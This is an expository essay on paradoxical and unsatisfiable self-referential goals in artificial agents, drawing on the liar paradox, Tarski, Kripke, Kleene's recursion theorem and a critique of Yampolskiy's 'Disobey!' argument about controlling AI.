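# Paradoxical and Unsatisfiable Self-Referential Goals in Artificial Agents

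## Goals, success conditions and how a goal can refer to itself

A self-referential goal is a goal whose condition for success mentions the goal itself, the agent that holds it, or that agent's own reasoning. Many such goals are ordinary. A person may want to become more patient, or to stop wanting cigarettes. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to become the type of agent that acts from compassion. Other self-referential goals are defective, because either nothing the agent does could achieve them or the question of whether it has achieved them has no consistent answer. Logicians have studied sentences with a similar defect since antiquity. The study of defective goals is much newer, and most of its tools come from logic and from decision theory, the theory of rational choice.

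### Agents, goals and utilities

An agent is anything, such as a person, a company or a chess program, that chooses among actions with some aim. Its final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, not as a step towards something else. For someone who buys an umbrella to stay dry, having the umbrella is not a final goal.

Every goal has a satisfaction condition, the statement that must be true for the goal to count as achieved. For a walker who wants to stay dry, the condition is "I arrive dry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person desires. Because of this parallel, puzzles about truth can become puzzles about achievement.

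A satisfaction condition only sorts outcomes into successes and failures, while a utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it can calculate the expected utility of an action, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that action: EU(A) = Σ P(outcome given A) × U(outcome). Standard decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility.

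The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calculates expected utility for a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The decision depends on how far apart the utilities are, as well as their order. If they were 4, 2 and 8, the walker would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would give 4.4 and taking it 4, so the walker should leave it.

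We can fit an all-or-nothing goal into the same scheme by assigning a utility of 1 to every outcome in which the satisfaction condition is true and 0 to every other outcome. Expected utility is then the probability of success. If the walker cares only about arriving dry, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 1 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4. The scheme assumes that each outcome either meets the condition or doesn't. This is clearly true in the umbrella example, but it is questionable for some self-referential goals.

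### Holding a goal and receiving an instruction

An agent's goals are different from the instructions it receives. An instruction is a piece of text or speech, which the agent can obey, refuse, misread or ask about, depending on the goals it already has. If an assistant whose goal is to be useful receives the order "disobey this order", it has to work out what response would be useful, but it does not acquire the goal of disobeying just by receiving the order.

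Bostrom suggests that a set of motivations may need to be integrated with an agent's decision processes before the agent can be said to have them. A sentence stored in memory that has no influence on what the agent does would not qualify. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, uses a looser test based on behaviour, in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is presumably among its goals. He also distinguishes a utility function that programmers write into a machine from one that merely summarises preferences the machine has for other reasons. An observer can inspect the text of the first but has to infer the second.

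It is hard to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting, mating) an observer can usually guess. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, many combinations of the two may predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which combination is the real one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent on grid tasks, altering the grid in ways that left the task equally difficult. The agent's behaviour remained goal-directed after those changes, although irrelevant features that resembled goals did affect it. The study also examined the model's internal representations, partly because behaviour alone can be misleading. For example,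 an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal.

That last difficulty gets worse for impossible goals. An agent with such a goal will always fail, however able it is, so an observer can't infer the goal from a pattern of success. Evidence that the agent holds the goal would have to come from its design, its internal workings, or what it does while trying.

### The liar sentence

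The best-known case of self-reference gone wrong is the liar sentence. Call it L:

L: L is not true.

A contradiction follows in three lines.

1. Suppose L is true. Then things are as L describes them, so L is not true.
2. Suppose L is not true. That is exactly the situation L describes, so L is true.
3. L is either true or not true, and in each case it is both.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), the argument needs only a sentence equivalent to its own untruth, ordinary logic, and rules for inferring a sentence from the claim that it is true and vice versa. L is worded with "not true" because, if it were "L is false", one could try replying that L is neither true nor false. That reply fails against "L is not true", since a sentence that is neither true nor false is still not true, and the contradiction returns. Classical logic also doesn't allow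 us to accept just one contradiction, because any statement follows from it.

Self-reference alone does not make a sentence paradoxical. "This sentence contains four words" refers to itself and is false, because it contains five. Goals can also refer to themselves harmlessly, but telling the harmless cases from the harmful ones takes some care.

### Name, description, construction

A designer who banned phrases such as "this goal" would catch only the crudest cases of paradoxical self-reference, because the liar paradox is not just a trick of language.

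A goal can refer to itself by name, as in "see to it that this goal is not achieved", or by description. Suppose an agent stores its goals in numbered files, and file 8 contains the goal "see to it that the goal in file 7 is not achieved". This goal refers to a different goal, but if it is copied into file 7, the copy refers to itself. The wording is the same in both files, so a designer who checked only the wording of each goal would miss the self-reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Charles Parsons with a similar example, in which someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that they are in room 101.

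A goal can also refer to itself indirectly, through other goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) describes a postcard whose front reads "the sentence on the back side is true" and whose back reads "the sentence on the front side is false". Neither sentence mentions itself, but together they produce a contradiction. Two goals could do the same if the first is to make the second succeed and the second is to make the first fail.

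A general description sometimes includes the agent without anyone intending it. In *Paradoxes*, Norton imagines HAL, a robot on a space station whose job is to repair exactly those robots that do not repair themselves. If HAL repairs himself, he is repairing a robot that repairs itself, which the job forbids. If he does not, he is one of the robots he has to repair. An employer could still issue this job description, but Norton concludes that no robot can fit it. It requires a robot to repair all the robots that do not repair themselves and to repair no others. Each requirement can be met on its own, but the two cannot be met together.

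Self-reference can also come from the agent's environment when the goal itself contains none. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant consider the goal of drawing an accurate map of the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build the road along a different route, so pursuing the ordinary goal of accuracy guarantees failure.

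### Self-reference in arithmetic

The third route, construction, makes self-reference possible even in a very simple language. The language of arithmetic can express statements about numbers, addition and multiplication, but it has no word for "this". The diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic, states that for any property the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property.

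In outline, the method gives every formula a code number, so that statements about formulas become statements about numbers. Some formulas have a blank, which can be filled with the formula's own code number. Arithmetic can describe this substitution because it is a calculation. One formula with a blank is "the sentence you get by filling the blank in formula number __ with that same number has property P". Filling its blank with its own code number produces a sentence that attributes P to the result of that same substitution, which is the sentence itself.

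Strictly speaking, such a sentence contains a calculation that leads back to it rather than a direct reference to itself, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which makes this distinction, adds that the sentence behaves mathematically as though it were self-referential. Logicians also call it a fixed point, a term for anything that a rule returns unchanged.

The logician Alfred Tarski used the lemma to build the liar sentence inside arithmetic. He proved that no consistent theory containing arithmetic can have a predicate "true" that makes every sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence is true. The same problem arises for a designer who wants a language that includes arithmetic, can express any satisfaction condition, and has a predicate "achieved" that applies correctly to every goal in the language. By Tarski's argument, that language contains a condition equivalent to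 "the goal with this condition is not achieved", even if the word "this" is forbidden, so the designer's rules contradict each other. The designer must limit either which goals the language can express or what "achieved" covers.

### A program that reads itself

Programs have a matching result, the recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. Yiannis Moschovakis recounts in *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem* (2010) that Kleene stated it in a short note of 1938 and proved it in two lines. By this theorem, for any task that a program could perform on a pair of inputs, the first being the text of some program, there is a program that performs the task with its own text as the first input. A programmer can therefore include the instruction "now take my own source code" in any program, and some real program will carry it out.

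The technique resembles an English instruction in the lecture notes *The Recursion Theorem*: "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes:". If the instruction is followed by a quoted copy of itself, anyone who carries it out will write the whole text again. The three lines of Python below use the same idea and expand a one-line program that only prints itself, from another set of notes, *Kleene's Recursion Theorem*.

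```python
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

The first line stores a template of the entire program, with a slot, `%r`, where the template itself belongs. (In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign.) The second line fills the slot with a quoted copy of the template. `me` then holds the exact text of all three lines, though the program never opens its own file. The third line uses that text, here by counting its characters, and prints 67.

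Counting characters is only an example, and a programmer can make the program do something else with its source code by changing the last line in both the program and the template. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, asks students to write a program that reads a text file and prints "That's me!" if the file matches its own source. He also stresses that no machine starts with its own description, so it builds one during the first part of its run, as this program does in its second line.

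Fenner also uses the theorem to show that no perfect predictor exists. Such a predictor would be a program that can tell whether any other program will answer yes to a given input. For any proposed predictor, Fenner writes a program that obtains its own text, uses the predictor to find out what it will answer, and then answers the opposite, so the predictor is wrong about that program.

Another of his exercises removes the predictor. The program runs a copy of itself on the same input, waits for a yes or no, and gives the opposite answer. It never answers, because each copy is waiting for a copy of its own. Running the program therefore produces no contradiction, although it resembles the liar sentence.

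So an agent that tried to compute directly whether it had achieved such a goal might never finish. A capable agent could notice that the computation will never end, stop it, and consider what to do instead. The goal would not help with that decision, because it still would not specify which outcomes count as success.

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, includes self-referential contradictions among four challenges to a leading theory of what advanced AI systems would want. Part of that theory is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If the thesis covers self-contradictory goals, it should be possible to describe a capable agent whose goal can be achieved only by not being achieved, and to say what that agent would do.

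## Telling contradictory, liar-like and harmless self-referential goals apart

What an agent can do with a defective goal depends on the defect, which is hard to judge from the goal's wording. For example, "press the button or fail at this goal" and "press the button and fail at this goal" differ by one word, but an agent can achieve the first just by pressing the button, while no action clearly achieves the second. A short calculation is enough to tell such goals apart.

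### Counting the answers that fit

Take an agent with a single choice, whether to press a button. Let a be 1 if it presses and 0 if it does not, and let S be 1 if its goal is achieved and 0 if not. The goal's satisfaction condition is then a formula φ(a, S), which comes out as 1 (true) or 0 (false). For an ordinary goal such as "press the button", the formula is just a. A self-referential goal may have S in its formula as well. Since a goal is achieved exactly when its condition is true, we can write

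S ↔ φ(a, S)

where ↔ means that the two sides have the same value. To test a goal, fix the action, try S = 0 and S = 1, and count how many of the two fit. A value that fits is a fixed point, because φ returns it unchanged.

Logicians use the same method on sentences. According to *Contextuality* (2020), much recent work on the paradoxes argues that these equations preserve what matters in sentences about truth. A paradox then appears as a set of equations with no solution.

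The test depends on a principle that Jerzak (2018), in *Paradoxical Desires*, calls the desire satisfaction schema: a desire that p is satisfied if and only if p. Jerzak sees some reason to doubt this principle for human desires. If John wants a beer and drinks a poisoned one, he has drunk a beer, but it is odd to say that he got what he wanted. Jerzak replies that the principle still holds for a person's strongest desire, since John must have wanted an unpoisoned beer all along. The doubt is weaker for a machine with an explicit satisfaction condition, because that condition defines success. If the designer forgets to exclude poison, the goal is badly written, but the machine can still achieve it by getting a poisoned beer.

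Here are six goals, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". "Fail" means "not achieve" throughout.

| Goal | φ(a, S) | If the agent presses | If it does not press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and do not press | a ∧ ¬a | Only S = 0 fits: failed | Only S = 0 fits: failed |
| Fail at this goal | ¬S | No value fits | No value fits |
| Achieve this goal | S | Both values fit | Both values fit |
| Press and fail at this goal | a ∧ ¬S | No value fits | Only S = 0 fits: failed |
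| Press or fail at this goal | a ∨ ¬S | Only S = 1 fits: achieved | No value fits |
| Press exactly if this goal is achieved | a ↔ S | Both values fit | No value fits |

In the last row, if the agent presses, its action matches the condition exactly when S is 1, so φ equals S and either value of S fits. If it does not press, its action matches the condition exactly when S is 0, so φ is the opposite of S and neither value fits.

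"Press and do not press" is a contradictory goal, so it is definitely unachieved whatever happens. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Nobody could do that, even for a large payment, so this goal also clearly fails.

"Fail at this goal" is liar-like, meaning that it would be achieved if and only if it were not achieved, so "achieved" and "failed" are both inconsistent verdicts. "Achieve this goal" is truth-teller-like, after the sentence "This sentence is true", because both verdicts are consistent and nothing settles which is right. An agent with this goal could immediately announce its success, a critic could call it a failure, and nobody could refute either of them.

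A designer can introduce this kind of indeterminacy by accident, for example by writing "press the button, and achieve this goal" with the second half meant only for emphasis. Taken literally, the condition is a ∧ S. Not pressing is still a failure, but pressing no longer guarantees success, because both values of S are then consistent with the condition. By contrast, a goal to become a compassionate agent refers to the agent and not to its own achievement, so S does not appear in its condition and the test finds exactly one value for each outcome.

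Once the action is fixed, φ is either always 0, always 1, the same as S, or the opposite of S. With two actions, this gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible patterns. In four of them, each action has exactly one value of S that fits. In seven, at least one action has no value that fits. These figures count formulas, so they don't measure how often people set such goals.

### When only one action is paradoxical

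An agent with the goal "press or fail at this goal" can achieve it by pressing. The goal is liar-like only if the agent does not press. Calling the whole goal paradoxical would hide that the agent can achieve it, so it is better to classify the goal separately for each action.

Eldridge-Smith (2015), in *Two Paradoxes of Satisfaction*, draws a similar distinction for predicates, the parts of sentences that describe things. Suppose someone's favourite predicate is "does not satisfy my favourite predicate". Then Crete satisfies it if and only if Crete does not, and the same goes for anything else. Kurt Grelling's older paradox uses the predicate "does not satisfy itself", which causes a contradiction only in special cases, such as when we apply it to itself. "Fail at this goal" resembles the favourite predicate, because every action leads to a contradiction, whereas "press and fail at this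 goal" is closer to Grelling's.

Giving a machine the goal in the last row of the table does not force it to press the button, since its arm might be broken. The statement S ↔ (a ↔ S) is true when a is 1 and false when a is 0, whatever S is, so anyone who assumes that S must have exactly one of the two values can "prove" that the agent presses. That proof fails because its assumption about S is wrong.

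One could try to save the assumption by denying that a machine that does not press the button ever had the goal. Jerzak rejects a similar move for desires. If one person's desire becomes paradoxical only because of what someone else wants, this view implies that the second person could remove that desire without changing anything about the first. In the button case, whether the machine had its goal in the morning would depend on whether its arm broke in the afternoon.

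Whether a self-referential goal is harmless can depend as much on facts outside the agent as on its actions. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, imagines that Jones's only remark about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Normally we could check this by going through Nixon's assertions. But suppose that they divide evenly into true and false, apart from one, which is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Jones's remark is then true if and only if it is false. Kripke concludes that we can't filter out paradoxical sentences by inspecting their form or meaning, because the same sentence is harmless when the facts are different.

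The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose a team has five goals on its list, and one of them, held by an agent, is that most of the goals on the list fail. Of the other four, two are bound to fail, one is bound to succeed, and one will succeed unless the agent sabotages it. If the agent sabotages it, three of the five goals fail and the agent achieves its own. If it doesn't, two of the other four fail and two succeed, so most of the five fail if and only if the agent's goal fails. This is the same pattern as "press or fail at this goal", with sabotage in place of pressing.

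### Opposite outputs and defied forecasts

The goal "Output something other than what you output" is contradictory, though it resembles a liar-like goal. If o is the agent's output, the goal requires o ≠ o, which is false for every output. This condition does not depend on the agent's success, S, so S = 0 is consistent and the agent fails.

Contradictory and liar-like goals are easy to confuse because both can be written as "x = not-x", which has no solution. In a contradictory goal, x is an action, so no action meets the demand and the agent fails. In a liar-like goal, x is the verdict on the goal, so even "failed" is not a consistent verdict.

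Goals to defy a forecast cause a similar confusion. An agent with such a goal acts like Fenner's program that does the opposite of what a predictor expects. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the conflict as an equation. If P is the forecast that the predictor reveals, either 0 or 1, and A is the agent's later action, defiance makes A = not-P, while accuracy requires P = A, so P = not-P, which has no solution.

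Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with two lights that flashes red when someone feeds it the forecast "green", and green when the forecast is "red". If the box's goal is to do the opposite of the forecast it is shown, it achieves that goal every time, but a predictor cannot show it a correct forecast.

More knowledge would not help the predictor. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that it writes 0 by default when it cannot find a solution. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the other system will do 1. Yet if the predictor wrote 1, the other system would do 0. Faster calculation would not help either if the forecast is due at a fixed time before the action, because the other system would still have time to respond. Even so, the action can be fully determined in advance, and someone who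 does not reveal the forecast can get it right. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, concludes only that nobody can predict an action while acting to disprove that prediction.

If the box instead does whatever is forecast, the predictor's equation becomes P = P, and any forecast it reveals will be correct. Ismael describes a similar freedom in an oracle that has to answer "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" The oracle cannot be wrong, so it can choose whichever answer has the effects it prefers. But if the question is whether the answer about to be displayed is "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. An oracle that must answer this question correctly with one of those two words has a plainly contradictory goal.

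The goal of defying an accurate forecast that the box never sees is equivalent to "output something other than what you output." An accurate forecast matches the box's action, so defying it would require A = not-A. Rummens and Cuypers point out that no such action can exist.

### What S is when no value fits

The test identifies the actions for which S has no consistent value, but it does not show how to interpret S in those cases. Logicians have proposed several ways to interpret sentences with the same problem, and each has different consequences for an agent.

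Tarski's approach divides language into levels. The lowest level has no word for truth, the next has a word for truth that applies only to sentences of the lowest level, and so on. If goals were divided the same way, "achieved₀" would apply only to goals that do not mention achievement. A goal that mentions "achieved₀" would belong to level 1, where the word for success is "achieved₁".

This scheme cannot express "fail at this goal" in the intended sense. The nearest substitute is "let this goal not be achieved₀". That goal belongs to level 1, so it is automatically not achieved₀. This satisfies its condition, so it is achieved₁ whatever the agent does. Whether the goal is achieved now has a clear answer, although a designer might object that it is a different goal.

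Kripke objects to levels because speakers often cannot know which one they need. In his example, Nixon and Dean each say that everything the other has said about Watergate is false. The same problem arises for two rivals, Ann and Bob, who each want all of the other's goals to fail. With fixed levels, at least one rival's goal cannot apply to the other's. Yet the outcome may be obvious. If Ann has already achieved some other goal, Bob's goal of making all her goals fail has failed. If all of Bob's other goals fail too, Ann achieves her goal of making all his goals fail.

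Kripke's theory has one word for truth, but some sentences have no truth value. Applied to goals, his method starts with none marked as achieved or failed. It marks every goal whose condition the facts already settle, uses those results to mark more goals, and stops when another round would add nothing. Marked goals are grounded, and the rest are ungrounded. An "or" statement is true as soon as one part is true, and an "and" statement is false as soon as one part is false. Pressing therefore achieves the goal "press or fail at this goal", even though its second half has no truth value by itself.

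Both "fail at this goal" and "achieve this goal" are ungrounded. Kripke distinguishes such cases by asking whether we could assign a verdict without causing a contradiction. We could assign either verdict to "achieve this goal", though the choice would be arbitrary. We could assign neither to "fail at this goal", which makes it paradoxical by Kripke's definition.

Kripke's standard is sometimes stricter than the counting test. One example is the goal "press, whether or not you achieve this goal", whose condition is a ∧ (S ∨ ¬S). If the agent presses, only S = 1 fits, so the goal is ordinary by the counting test. But under the rules just described, "S or not S" has no value until S has one, so the goal stays ungrounded. Kripke notes that another method, Bas van Fraassen's supervaluations, makes every statement of the form "P or not P" true even when P has no value. With that method, pressing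 achieves the goal.

An agent that accepts Kripke's theory must not conclude that a goal is not achieved from the fact that it has no truth value. That step would bring the contradiction back, as it did for the liar sentence. Jerzak also prefers to leave paradoxical desires without a definite verdict. He argues that when a claim may be indeterminate, we cannot conclude that it is false because supposing it leads to a contradiction, as we could in ordinary logic.

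Glut theories instead accept that S is both 1 and 0. They must also give up the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction, because otherwise an agent could use its paradoxical goal to prove any claim, such as that pressing the button cures cancer. Jerzak mentions this option but prefers a gap.

| Goal | Tarski's levels | Kripke's theory | Glut theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail at this goal | Achieved₁ either way | No value either way | Achieved and failed either way |
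| Press and fail at this goal | Achieved₁ by pressing | Pressing: no value. Not pressing: failed | Pressing: achieved and failed. Not pressing: failed |
| Press or fail at this goal | Achieved₁ either way | Pressing: achieved. Not pressing: no value | Pressing: achieved. Not pressing: achieved and failed |

For "press or fail at this goal", the agent has no reason not to press under any of these theories. "Press and fail at this goal" is harder. Not pressing brings only failure. On a glut theory, pressing brings both success and failure, so an agent that wants success should press, but one that mainly wants to avoid failure gains nothing by it. On Kripke's theory, pressing brings neither success nor failure, so it helps only the agent that wants to avoid failure. The agent therefore needs both a theory of truth and a rule for comparing ordinary failure with a gap or a glut.

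We can also allow values between 0 and 1, as *The Liar and Related Paradoxes* does. If S is the degree of success, "Fail at this goal" becomes S = 1 − S, which has the solution ½, but it is unclear what half-achieving a goal would mean for the agent.

### Dates that break the circle

A designer can avoid this choice by making a goal refer to an earlier goal instead of itself. Suppose Monday's goal is to press the button, and on each later day the goal is "fail at yesterday's goal". If the agent presses the button on Monday, it achieves Monday's goal, fails Tuesday's and achieves Wednesday's. Each day's equation contains the previous day's S, which already has a value. Tarski's levels remove the circularity similarly, by making each goal refer only to achievement at a lower level.

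The repair removes the paradox, but it also leaves the agent with nothing to do. By Tuesday morning, the result of Monday's goal is already fixed, so nothing the agent does on Tuesday affects whether it achieves Tuesday's goal.

References to the future are less safe. If the goal every day, forever, is "fail at tomorrow's goal", each day's result depends on the next day's. The agent could consistently succeed on only the odd days or only the even days, but nothing determines which. If there were a last day with an ordinary goal, its result would settle all the earlier ones. Kripke gives a similar example with an infinite series of sentences of the form "the next sentence is true".

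Goals can become circular again when their labels repeat. Suppose an agent has seven permanent goals, named after the days of the week, and each is to fail at the goal named after the day before. Monday's goal refers to Sunday's, Sunday's to Saturday's, and so on back to Monday's. Each goal is achieved if and only if the one it refers to is not, so after seven reversals, Monday's goal is achieved if and only if it is not. With an even number of goals, the reversals cancel out and there are two consistent solutions. The smallest case is a pair of agents that each want the other to fail. For the corresponding pair of sentences, *Revisiting the Aerts-Broekaert-Smets quantum model of the liar paradox* (2026) lists the two solutions, each with one sentence true and the other false.

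Circles of this kind are hard to find by checking a few goals at a time. *Contextuality* describes loops of any length, made of sentences whose equations are inconsistent together but consistent if any one is left out. The same is true of the weekday goals, so a designer who checked any six of the seven would find no contradiction.

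## Orders and desires that are fulfilled only if they are not

The order "Do not fulfil this order", given to a machine, is liar-like and is the counterpart of the goal "fail at this goal". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that people will never fully control advanced AI, has based an impossibility argument on such an order. Philosophers have found the same structure in desires, including pairs in which each desire looks ordinary on its own.

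### The "Disobey!" argument

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car takes the order almost literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it has concluded the passenger needs exercise. He claims that none of these can guarantee both safety and control, and he uses the order "Disobey!" to argue against explicit control.

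He states the argument in two sentences. With the missing steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. An AI is under explicit control only if it obeys every order.
2. "Disobey!" is an order.
3. When the AI receives this order, it either obeys or disobeys.
4. If it obeys, it disobeys, because that is what the user ordered. So it violates the order.
5. If it disobeys, it violates the order directly.
6. Either way, the AI has violated an order, so it is not under explicit control.

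Yampolskiy contrasts "Disobey!" with the order "draw a four-sided triangle". An AI can't fulfil either order, but the triangle order is plainly contradictory, while "Disobey!" is liar-like because following it forces the AI to disobey it. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular version of the paper, he concludes more generally that such orders show that full safe explicit control is impossible.

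The argument uses only half of the paradox. An AI that disobeys has done what the user told it to, so by the same reasoning it has obeyed. We could therefore change the last two steps and "prove" that the AI obeys the order whatever it does. Since a liar-like order supports both conclusions equally well, we have good reason to trust neither.

An order to draw a four-sided triangle would serve the argument better, because an AI that receives it definitely fails. If a single failure makes an AI uncontrolled, the paradox is unnecessary. But by that standard nobody controls a pencil, since nobody can draw a four-sided triangle with one.

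The same paper contains a more useful standard, which Yampolskiy takes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. A system is controllable if a control signal can move it around its entire configuration space, the set of all states it could be in. A car meets this standard if it stops, turns and accelerates whenever the driver chooses. There is no state in which a car both fulfils and does not fulfil the same order, so its failure to do both doesn't count against the driver's control.

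Part of Yampolskiy's argument survives, because it concerns complete certainty, which a single exception rules out, and no machine can meet the specification "fulfil every order, whatever it is". The fault is in the specification, as it was in Norton's job description for HAL, the repair robot. A designer can fix it by exempting orders that nobody could fulfil. The argument doesn't show any loss of safety, because a car that is told "Disobey!" and carries on to its destination has hurt nobody. The paper mentions better reasons to be wary of literal obedience, such as ambiguous language and malevolent users.

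von Wendt and Ellen summarised the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. One commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence poses severe problems, but objected that the arguments were "primarily about grossly non-central semantics". As I would put it in plainer terms, they depend on what "control" means in marginal cases, when what people want to know is whether the machine will stop when they tell it to.

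The same commenter complained that the paper examines only the two extremes, explicit and delegated control, and dismisses everything between them. Linda Linsefors, who gave feedback on the summary, thought the summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. The point about semantics seems right as a criticism of "Disobey!", but it doesn't affect the survey, which doesn't rely on paradoxical orders.

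### What exactly did the user order?

In a footnote, Yampolskiy gives "disobey me" and "disobey my orders" as longer versions of "Disobey!", but "disobey my orders" has several meanings. Suppose the user has also told a household robot to close the window.

If "disobey my orders" means "disobey at least one of my orders", the robot can fulfil it by leaving the window open. The order then has the same form as "press or fail at this goal". The robot has still violated the order about the window, so Yampolskiy could say that it remains uncontrolled. But that problem is only a conflict between two orders, which human employees often face, and is unrelated to the liar paradox.

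If the user means "disobey every one of my orders", the robot fails if it closes the window. Leaving it open brings back the paradox, because whether the robot obeys the order to disobey then depends on whether it also disobeys that same order.

The user might instead mean "from now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", with that order itself exempt, which is not paradoxical. A user who wants the window closed can say "open the window", and at least where there are only two options, a robot that reliably disobeys is as easy to control as one that reliably obeys.

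"Disobey" is ambiguous too. A soldier who sleeps through an order has not obeyed it, but we wouldn't normally say he disobeyed it. In this sense of the word, step 3 is false, since a machine that doesn't understand "Disobey!" neither obeys nor disobeys. It was told to disobey and didn't, so it failed to carry out the order. To restore the paradox, the user has to say "do not fulfil this order", much as the liar sentence needs "not true" instead of "false".

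One could also reject step 2 by denying that a paradoxical order is an order. Vanderveken (1980), in *Illocutionary logic and self-defeating speech acts*, studied speech acts whose conditions of success contradict each other, such as "I assert that I do not make any assertion". If an order has to be something its recipient could carry out, "Disobey!" may fail in a similar way, and the machine has no order to violate. On the other hand, Ask Philosopher's *‘Ignore all rules’ paradox* (2016) treats "Find me a square circle" and "Ignore all the rules" as commands that nobody can obey because of their logical structure. An impossible command is still a command, just as a necessarily false statement is still a statement.

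Denying that these are orders is also awkward when there are two of them. Suppose a user says "Do not fulfil the order I give you tomorrow" on Monday and "Fulfil yesterday's order" on Tuesday. If Tuesday's order had been to close the window, Monday's would have been an odd but usable order. So either Tuesday's words stopped Monday's from having been an order, or Monday's words prevented the user from giving a simple order on Tuesday. It seems easier to accept that the user gave two orders and that neither can be consistently judged fulfilled or unfulfilled.

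Yampolskiy says similar puzzles are known as the Genie Paradox and the Servant Paradox. He gives no source for either name, and neither does *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2022 version of his paper. The genie may come from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which Achilles tells a genie, "I wish my wish would not be granted". Students in *CMSI 2310*, a computing course at LMU, are given the study question of why this wish has an indescribable effect. Another study question is about Achilles' earlier request for a wish about wishes, which has to pass through an infinite chain of genies. The chain resembles Tarski's levels of language, and Achilles gets into trouble once he has permission to ignore them. The Servant Paradox has no equally obvious origin.

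### Mal and Ben

Orders and wishes need someone to carry them out, but a desire can be paradoxical without anyone expressing it. Jerzak imagines two acquaintances, the malevolent Mal and the benevolent Ben. Mal most wants Ben not to get what he most wants, while Ben most wants Mal to get what she most wants.

Suppose that Mal gets what she wants. Then Ben doesn't get what he wants, which was for Mal to get what she wants, so she doesn't get it after all. Now suppose that Mal doesn't get what she wants. Then Ben must get what he wants, so Mal gets what she wants too. If m means that Mal's strongest desire is satisfied, and b that Ben's is, the two desires give us

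m ↔ ¬b and b ↔ m, and therefore b ↔ ¬b.

Each desire would be unproblematic if paired with a different one. If Ben's strongest desire were for a beer, Mal's desire would be satisfied whenever he went without one. Jerzak also distinguishes the case from ordinary inner conflict, as when someone wants both to drink a third glass of wine and to avoid a hangover. That person will satisfy one desire and frustrate the other, but there is no consistent way to say whose desire is satisfied in the case of Mal and Ben.

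Pruss (2009) had earlier told almost the same story, about Malefa and Bonnie, in *The liar paradox and desire*. Pruss wanted a case that was easier to imagine than the usual example, a person whose only desire is to have no satisfied desires.

Jerzak considers three ways out. The simplest is to deny that the case is possible, because perhaps nobody can have a desire about whether somebody else's desire is satisfied. But a parent can want to give their daughter whatever she most wants for her birthday without knowing what that is. Mal's behaviour could also be hard to explain without such a desire. She swats away whatever Ben reaches for and destroys his job applications. She tries to keep ice cream from him when he wants it, and would do the same with macaroons if he wanted those instead. An observer who thinks she only wants Ben to have no ice cream will make bad predictions as soon as he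 changes his mind.

A more cautious response is to accept that each desire is possible but deny that they can occur together. Suppose Ben most wants his friend Monika to get a job. He then forgets about Monika, reflects on what a fine person Mal is, and hopes that Mal gets whatever she most wants. On this view, either Ben's change of heart makes Mal lose her desire, or Ben does not acquire the desire he seems to have.

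Philosophers accept that the outside world can affect what people are able to think about. In Hilary Putnam's famous example, people on a distant planet have lakes full of a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. Their thoughts about "water" are not about H₂O, because they have never come into contact with any. Jerzak accepts this example because the lack of contact explains why they can't have thoughts about H₂O. Mal and Ben, by contrast, know each other and understand what a desire is, so the only reason to deny that they have these desires is to avoid the contradiction.

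The next option is to deny that a desire is satisfied exactly when its content comes true. The man who gets a poisoned beer may be an exception, although Jerzak thinks the principle holds for strongest desires. Even if it doesn't, he can rebuild the paradox by the same derivation with weaker notions, such as what Mal seems to desire and whether Ben's desire seems to be satisfied. The weaker the notion, the harder it is to explain why the principle should fail for it.

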